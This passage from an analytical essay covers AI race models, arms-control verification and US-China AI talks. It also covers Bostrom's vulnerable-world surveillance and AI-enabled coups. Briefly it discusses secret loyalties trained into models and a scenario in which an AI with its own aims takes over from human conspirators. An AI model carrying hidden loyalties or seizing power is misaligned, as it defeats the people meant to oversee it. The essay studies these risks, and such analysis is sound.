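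| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Continuously, and they can change speed | The rival's capability, perhaps after a lag | Pacing is easier at middling hazards |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Continuously, but stopping is final | Whether the rival has stopped | Usually helpful, but sometimes harmful when trust is low |

When rivals choose only once, knowing that the race is close lets them see how little safety they must sacrifice to win. If they can respond to each other's choices, the same knowledge can show each that the other has kept its promise. Companies and governments make decisions repeatedly, so models with repeated choices are more realistic for most of a race. Near the end, however, a government might believe that its next decision will decide the race. Its situation would then resemble the single-choice race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues,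 where detailed knowledge of a rival's position can be dangerous.

Restraint also depends on who suffers the disaster. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each firm can rely to some extent on the other's wish to survive. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, the risk falls only on the player that cuts corners, as it does in the experiment. A careful player then has less reason to fear a reckless rival's accident and may even gain from it. AI companies could face either situation, since a failed product might ruin only its maker, while a superintelligence nobody controlled would threaten everyone. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms ignore harm to the public, and say pacing would be easier if firms cared about it.

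### What the models leave out

None of the four models in the table includes false alarms. In *Racing to Ruin*, the news that a rival has stopped may be late but is never wrong. If false alarms were possible, a firm that promised to race forever after any sign of cheating could start a permanent race because of an accounting error. The models also leave out the risk that monitoring reveals secrets a rival could use, which is a major reason for governments to refuse monitoring.

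*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms and assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever they do. Real companies could move researchers and chips from building more capable AI to making it safe, which would raise *g* and mean that firms give up less by pacing. The model also fixes a maximum speed, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research. If a secret lead made a firm faster, the firm could gain much more by hiding its progress, and the longest tolerable lag would probably be shorter.

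Finally, the players in all four models know how dangerous the race is. In reality, one company might think that going above the safety threshold carries a 2% yearly chance of disaster while another thinks it carries a 20% chance. With the numbers used above, the first company would want to race and the second would want to pace, even if each could see everything the other did. Evidence about the danger, such as safety test results, might do more to help them agree than another count of their chips.

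## Why rivals would agree to be watched, and why they refuse

A government that lets a rival watch its AI projects can prove that it is keeping its promises, but it may also show the rival what to copy or where to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

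Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would see more than whether the state was cheating. They find the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms, fear of secret cheating, incomplete. Such inspections would remove that fear, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race without having to trust each other.

### Enough to catch cheating, but not enough to expose secrets

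An agreement needs monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it but reveals so little else that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or rearm. If no level of monitoring does both, no agreement is possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm and another watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, monitoring deters cheating when

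[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds before the other state can respond, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what success is worth to the cheater compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the two states together save by having an agreement, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for keeping it. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

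Suppose that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. Suppose also that inspections expose more secrets as they catch more cheating, and become unsafe once they catch more than 50% of it. A method that exposed half as many secrets at the same detection rate would be safe even if it caught all the cheating.

| Chance that cheating succeeds before the rival responds | Detection rate needed | Agreement possible with ordinary inspections? | Agreement possible with checks half as revealing? |
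|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 39% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 94% | No | Yes |
| 25% | No rate is enough | No | No |

In this made-up example, checks that reveal less make an agreement possible in the third row but not in the fourth, where cheating works so quickly that even certain detection doesn't deter it. Coe and Vaynman avoid such cases by assuming that a state can do little arming before its rival reacts. That assumption is reasonable for missile factories, but it might not hold for AI that speeds up its own development.

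### A treaty that worked and inspections that failed

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles' launchers could move at night and escape detection by satellites, so verifying the ban would require inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors near American stealth technology and radar.

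When the talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators looked for a narrower check. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell which missile was leaving without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. Both governments accepted that inspectors might miss some violations. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would weaken the country less than they would embarrass its generals by revealing waste and incompetence.

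Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War went much worse. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so the United States would accept only very intrusive inspections as proof that Iraq had given them up. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and anyone who inspected them would learn how he protected himself. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

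Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed visits to these places, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. They may be too confident, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and the United States might have wanted Saddam gone anyway. But the case shows that a state with no banned weapons can have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

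States can avoid the trade-off by limiting only what they can already see. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, and relied on spies and newspapers to catch cheating. They failed to agree on aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Satellites later made the SALT I agreement between the superpowers possible. It limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles themselves.

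### What inspections of AI would expose

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Biotechnology is much harder to control, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers.

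A government could therefore agree to limit the size or number of its data centres and let its rival check by satellite. This would be the nearest equivalent to SALT I. But each side could still use its permitted chips as it liked, and the limit would constrain AI capabilities less each year as algorithms improved.

Checking limits on training would require access to the chips or their records. Daley thinks this access could reveal how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national-security work, and how a company organises its training. Some of this would help a rival plan an attack. Even in peacetime, a rival could use knowledge of a training method to improve its own AI.

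The risks also differ between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a state with a free press and privately run sites than for one whose government controls both, since the open state has fewer secrets to lose. By that reasoning, China would reveal more political and military information than the United States. But American companies would have to share valuable commercial secrets with inspectors from their main foreign competitor.

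A neutral inspector could reduce these risks by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that neither had planted spies in it. Spies are a reasonable worry, given the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq. The jointly guarded testing centre that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to reduce the need for such trust.

### How solving one verification problem can worsen another

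Daley applies these ideas to an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing power. Companies would keep records that were hard to alter undetected. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep improving their AI without limits, but neither would be taken by surprise.

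Even this modest agreement could get caught in a loop:

1. One government worries that the records will reveal secrets, so it hands over less information.
2. The other government becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more worried about its secrets.

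AI can make governments more wary of being monitored. Software that detects undeclared training might also work out from routine records how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Combining those records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data would reveal more. Governments would also have to consider what a rival's future AI could learn from records the rival stores today. A government might therefore reject a more capable monitoring system because it could also expose more secrets.

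Governments also have no purely technical way to decide how much proof is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. Opponents of the ban pointed out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal. Nobody knew how practical this would be, and the opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and eventually settled for a ban that left out underground tests.

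Daley calls his main remedy filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

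He also wants experts from both sides to test ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents can't treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Scientists similarly developed and tested methods for nuclear tests that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive ban. That work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

The INF sensor suggests that governments can escape the loop. It made cheating easier to catch and inspections safer because it was limited to one narrow question. Daley's warning applies most strongly to systems that collect large amounts of data and rely on the rival to ignore most of it. Hashes and pass-or-fail tests are closer to the INF sensor. If engineers can make them secure, they could make considerably more agreements possible, though they would not settle how much remaining doubt to accept.

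### What the leader loses and the follower gains

Daley's agreement is most attractive when neither country expects to keep a lead for long. Each then gives up little by warning the other, and both avoid a panicked response to a surprise. If one country expects its lead to become decisive, its rival will want the agreement, but the leader may not, because advance warning gives the rival time to catch up or interfere.

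The leader also has more that rivals would want to copy. If the United States and China exchanged equally detailed information about how they trained their best models, China would probably learn more, because the American models are better. The exchange could therefore narrow the American lead.

A leader can lose some of its advantage even without inspections. A rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, and may be able to get those answers as an ordinary customer. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its model on the outputs of Western models, despite rules against doing so, but they present no evidence for this. If it is true, refusing inspections protects a leader's advantage less than it seems to, but American companies also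 have more reason to be suspicious of a Chinese request to see their work.

Countries that are behind also have things to hide. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A full count of China's chips could show how far behind it was, and the serial numbers might help American investigators trace smuggling routes. China would have to weigh these risks against the value of being warned about American progress.

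According to VOA, an American broadcaster, former national security official Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes cooperation difficult because both countries still hope to win. McGuire thinks talks could still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Why a leader might want to prove restraint

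The strongest reason for a leader in AI to let its rivals watch it is that they might attack if they expect it to dominate them. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The aim would be to protect the United States from a preventive war.

The United States might not need to reassure its rivals completely. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones come true. It then sees a 10% chance of disaster. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%. A government that would risk war to avoid a 10% chance of disaster might not do so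 to avoid a 5% chance.

Reassurance is still difficult, because a state that wants to dominate others has every reason to pretend that it doesn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares several kinds of signal:

- **Public promises.** Breaking one would damage the country's reputation, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care.
- **Money spent now.** This works badly, because an aggressive state would gladly pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate.
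- **Deposits.** The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. This gives it a material reason to behave, but the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination.
- **Limits on the AI itself.** Developers could train models to refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and technology developed with AI might be dangerous even if the AI was not.

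All these signals could become less reliable over time. A deposit that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and an aggressive government might replace a restrained one. Limits on the AI would also bring back the trade-off, because a rival would need to inspect the models to confirm the limits, and then make sure there were no secret models without them.

A combination of signals could still be worthwhile if rivals needed reassurance only for the few years before they expected to catch up. Regular talks could help by showing whether a new government had changed its aims. But an aggressive leader can easily lie in talks, so a frightened rival will want evidence that is hard to fake. Letting inspectors in would be better evidence than another promise, because a leader preparing a breakout would have more to lose from their visit.

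### The case against counting and capping AI

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject the whole approach. Arms control usually involves counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general capability used throughout the economy. The same model could write a legal document and then help with a cyberattack, without any change that an inspector could count. They argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped in any useful way.

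Dodge and Hochberg also expect any agreement to favour China. They argue that American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would let its own companies cheat. China would also benefit, as the follower, if the rules slowed the leader. They would prefer the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise. They disclose in a closing note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper that contains the argument about counting.

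This objection is convincing against controls on how people use finished models, but much weaker against monitoring large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Daley accepts that training is only a temporary stand-in for capability, since models can also improve by using more computing power after training. He defends monitoring it because it can give warning before a model is finished, and he expects governments to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

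Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. To deny China advanced hardware, including chips already in circulation, American officials would have to know where it was and who was renting it. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak badly. If China agreed to monitoring, American officials could get information that they don't get from export controls alone.

Their point about enforcement is harder to answer. Even good monitoring is of little use to governments that will not act on what they learn, as the Treaty of Versailles showed. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty's arms limits and did too little to stop it. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Its end is little evidence of whether inspections worked, because they had stopped in 2001.

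### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and perhaps to warn each other of accidents. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

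Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent that broke into computers in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents.

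Even this channel involves the transparency-security trade-off, because a government that reports an escaped agent also reveals something about what its companies are building and how well they control it. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing test methods is a plausible place to start because it would reveal much less than sharing models or training records.

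Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident system, but its scope and operation were still unclear. This is weaker than the White House's announcement in September. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention American chip controls. Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China had threatened countermeasures.

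According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), Trump also told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. Trump's position might still allow a deal with China alone, since the two countries could inspect each other without giving authority to a global body. But he has warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, and limits agreed with China alone would raise the same worry.

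On 20 November, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two governments would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither this report nor the coverage of the September and November summits mentions any agreement to let either country inspect the other's AI companies or data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

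## What a single controller would have to watch

A government may refuse to let a rival inspect its data centres because it hopes to win the race outright. If it won and became the sole controller of the most powerful AI, it would no longer need to negotiate inspections with an equal. But it would still have to find anyone building a second system, and nobody could inspect the controller.

### Outsiders and insiders

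The controller could look for outsiders using the same sales records, satellites and surprise inspections that rivals might use on each other. It would find this easier than rivals would, because it could order companies and weaker governments to accept inspections without accepting any itself. A large lead would also give it time, since a secret project would have to catch up before it became dangerous. But the controller could never stop looking, because any project it missed could keep growing.

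People inside the organisation would be harder to guard against, because they would already have access to the controller's models and chips. An engineer might copy a model. A manager in charge of a million H100s might divert 0.1% of them to a private project, and those 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit for a training run in less than two weeks. A researcher might train a secret loyalty into models that the army was about to adopt.

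The most dangerous insiders may be the most senior ones, who would normally decide whom to monitor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude in *AI-enabled coups* that the people most likely to seize power with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If AGI became cheap to build, the controller would have to watch far more people. The best-known argument for watching everybody comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about dangerous technology in general.

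Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered, in the 1930s, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and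 metal. Very few people want to destroy a city, but some of those who do would have done it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
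- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

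| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with it. |
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Mass destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group causes it. |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. |
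| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up. |

Bostrom suggests that the race to superintelligence could be a Type 2a danger, since a leading developer might launch an unsafe AI to avoid losing to someone more reckless. That danger involves a few companies and states. AGI would become a Type 1 danger only if small groups could build it and do enormous harm with it. A controller would then have a reason to watch the whole population.

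### Why Bostrom pairs policing with global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop developing technology, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing down particular dangerous technologies is more practical, but it mostly delays the danger.

The second is to change people's motives. This does little against Type 1 dangers, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that 10,000 such people exist, and that the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of destructive people would then prevent disaster only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom suggests that halving their number would reduce the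 risk by 5% or 10%.

That leaves preventive policing, which means stopping people before they commit a terrible act, and global governance, which means making states cooperate. Policing cannot prevent a nuclear war that governments have reasons to start. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might even make such wars more likely, since modern states have fought the bloodiest wars in history by taxing and conscripting their people. Global governance could restrain those governments, but it could not stop someone working alone in a basement.

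Some dangers would require both a global authority and surveillance. If one person could release a disease that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because it valued their privacy. On this argument, a global authority would have to compel that country to monitor its people, and no country could opt out.

Bostrom also suggests that a global authority could keep some nuclear weapons as protection against a breakout. The equivalent for AGI would be an authority that kept the strongest AI for itself, which would make it a single controller. His hypothesis doesn't require this authority to be democratic, and one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be sufficient.

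### The worn surveillance device

To show what intensive policing could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones record in all directions, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive to identify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects.

If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

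The tag could help a controller find secret AI research. Encryption would not protect a researcher, because the cameras would show what they typed and what was on their screen.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the technology might reach that price, but he doesn't estimate what the system would have cost in 2019. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. A smaller version would put tags only on people the authorities considered a special concern. For a controller of AGI, AI researchers would be the obvious people to start with.

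The system would take years to build, but a black ball might give only days or hours of warning, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that someone would only have to switch on.

Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help a majority impose its way of life on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. His paper gives a reason for more surveillance, but how strong that reason is depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

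*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the drawbacks of such surveillance probably outweigh the benefits. In the best case, the surveillance would be global and democratic, but the post argues that this is very unlikely. Surveillance that wasn't global would work less well, and undemocratic surveillance would make totalitarian rule more likely. This is a strong objection to building the system now, but it would be weaker if mass destruction had already become easy, because doing nothing might then be worse.

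### Replacing the people who watch and enforce

Until recently, no government could have run anything like the High-tech Panopticon, because it would have needed too many watchers. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes about four full-time workers. Watching eight billion people would take about 34 billion workers. Even if each worker could follow 50 people at once, it would take about 670 million.

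AI could greatly reduce the number of officers needed to watch everyone. If it passed on one minute of each person's life a month for an officer to review, about 830,000 full-time officers could cover the world. At one minute a day, it would take about 25 million.

Governments also need people to act on what the watchers find. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants today. If enough of these people refuse to arrest protesters or carry out illegal orders, the ruler loses power. An AI workforce might not refuse, and Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which this could help a small group to stage a coup:

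- Developers could make AI systems loyal to the head of an institution, where the people they replace would have been loyal to its rules.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways this could happen. Conspirators could take over an existing army that relied on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances step by step.

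The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. It is also stronger for surveillance than for physical control, because a ruler would need reliable robots or drones to replace police and soldiers entirely. But if AI did most of the work, a small loyal force might be enough to do the rest.

A coup like this might not leave its leader in charge for long. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued on LessWrong that the conspirators would have to trust AI with the power to take over a country, but would have too few human helpers to control it. An AI with its own aims could then take over from them.

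### Whether tyranny could become permanent

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter he excerpted in draft on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such a regime might last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were brief. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

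Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession. A regime survives only if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the last. But if free countries also exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously far behind, and what the leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system. In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan gives Mikhail Gorbachev's generation as an example. He believes Stalin would have saved the Soviet Union by killing a few million people, and that Gorbachev's half-hearted communists were not ruthless enough to do it.

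A world government would have no free countries to compete with, so it would not need to expose its future leaders to them. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the greatest political danger. He considers anything that solves the problem of succession the greatest technological danger. AI might solve it, because if a dead ruler's AI systems kept enforcing his orders, it would matter much less whether his successors believed in those orders.

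Caplan bases his theory on a handful of regimes, and historians can explain the Soviet collapse in other ways, such as economic failure. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice with a rich, free rival next door. This suggests that tyranny can survive succession without AI, and that outside competition doesn't always end it.

In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and he made it long before modern AI.

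According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No regime has come close to doing all this. But a single controller of AGI would already have dealt with its foreign competitors in AI, and the surveillance it used to find secret projects could also help it find dissidents.

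### Who would watch the controller

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. A single controller could adopt most of them, but would have to enforce them against itself.

| Safeguard | Could a single controller adopt it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misusing AI | Yes | The controller can change or ignore them. |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Yes | The auditors depend on the controller for access. |
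| Sharing the best AI with several institutions | Yes | The controller may appoint the people who run them. |
| Buying critical systems from independent suppliers | Only if it allows other developers | Those developers could become rivals. |

As a related safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the surveillance system can work, and showing each official only the information they need. The number of bodies matters a great deal. Suppose a corrupt ruler has a 10% chance each year of winning over any particular overseer, and an honest overseer approves a justified search 90% of the time.

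| Approval needed from | Yearly chance that the ruler gets it corruptly | Chance that honest overseers approve a justified search |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 90% |
| Three out of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three out of five looks best in this made-up example, but that assumes the overseers are independent. If the ruler appointed all five, one change of government might corrupt them all at once, and the risk would be close to 10% again. Even with independent overseers, a yearly risk of about 0.9% grows to about 58% over a century, and under a single controller one failure might be permanent.

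Publishing the rules would let citizens see when the controller broke them, but citizens would also need a way to respond. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post thought a carefully planned world constitution could divide power well enough to hamper a despot, who would also have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Another replied that governments already often ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

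The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same objection. Other countries with their own AGI could offer dissidents refuge, publish what the controller wanted to hide, and use their AI to check software bought from the controller for secret loyalties.

Rivals are an imperfect check, though. They did not stop Stalin or Mao from killing millions of their own people, and two tyrannies could balance each other while both oppressed their citizens. On Caplan's account, rivals do more to limit how long a tyranny lasts than how cruel it is.

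### One Western project or several

A smaller version of this choice could arise much sooner. Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their AGI developers into one project, like the Manhattan Project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares this with keeping several separate projects.

A single project would be easier to protect from spies and hackers because they would have fewer places to attack. It would also end the race among Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. The project might move faster and build a lead so large that neither side felt pressure to rush, or it might frighten China into speeding up. It might also move more slowly, since large government projects tend to be bureaucratic and a single team might try fewer ideas.

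The main drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. If several companies have comparable AI and the leaders of one attempt a coup, the others may be able to resist. In a single project, the same few people would control all the best Western systems. Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear which arrangement is better overall, but they tentatively think a single project would be worse for this reason. They would rather improve the safeguards for both arrangements than campaign for either, and they describe their analysis as a rough research note.

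This tentative judgement is reasonable, but several companies check one another only if they are independent. If one president could order all of them to supply the same army, an AI-enabled coup led from the White House might face little more resistance than it would under a single project.

### The best case for a single controller

The case for a single controller is strongest if it begins with good aims and real checks on its power. It would have no race to win, and so no reason to cut corners on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team with no rival could take every precaution without risking defeat.

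Enforcement would also be simpler, because a single controller could shut down a suspicious data centre the same day without persuading another government or fearing its retaliation. With only one AGI holder, there would be fewer chances of a breakout.

However, if someone inside seized power, nobody outside would have comparable AI to resist with. The risk might not be low, because a single controller is an organisation with many members. If ten of its senior officials each had an independent 1% chance of attempting a coup in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be almost 10%. Being able to shut down a data centre in a day is also an advantage only if the controller is right to do it, since the people it acts against could not appeal to anyone else.

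Without a race, safety would be possible but not guaranteed. An overconfident controller could still build a dangerous AI, and would have no competitor to point out the mistake. Most importantly, these benefits begin only once there is a single controller. A country that tried to become that controller by outpacing the others would have to run the race that a single controller is supposed to prevent, and might provoke a war.

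Governments could avoid that race by building AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, though Forethought says most of the series is work in progress and that it doesn't plan to continue this line of research. Partners in a joint project could oversee one another from the start, which would be a better check than auditors appointed by a single ruler. But each partner would still have to make sure the others weren't secretly building a second AGI at home, so they would need many of the same inspections as rivals would.

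## How far monitoring would spread, and what could limit it

Rivals, partners in a joint project and a single controller could all begin by watching large data centres, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. That might not remain enough, because each year developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, so the smallest computer that could produce a dangerous model keeps shrinking. To stay equally safe, governments would also have to watch smaller computers, which belong to many more people.

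### How fast the danger line falls

If a capability takes *C* operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ.

A capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² in five years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 1.3 × 10²¹ if it fell sixfold.

These differences would change which rules apply under the MIRI draft agreement. A run of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the threshold above which the draft bans training. If the same capability took 4 × 10²² operations, training it would need only the inspectors' approval. At 1.3 × 10²¹, anyone could train it without telling anybody, unless the coalition had lowered its limits in the meantime.

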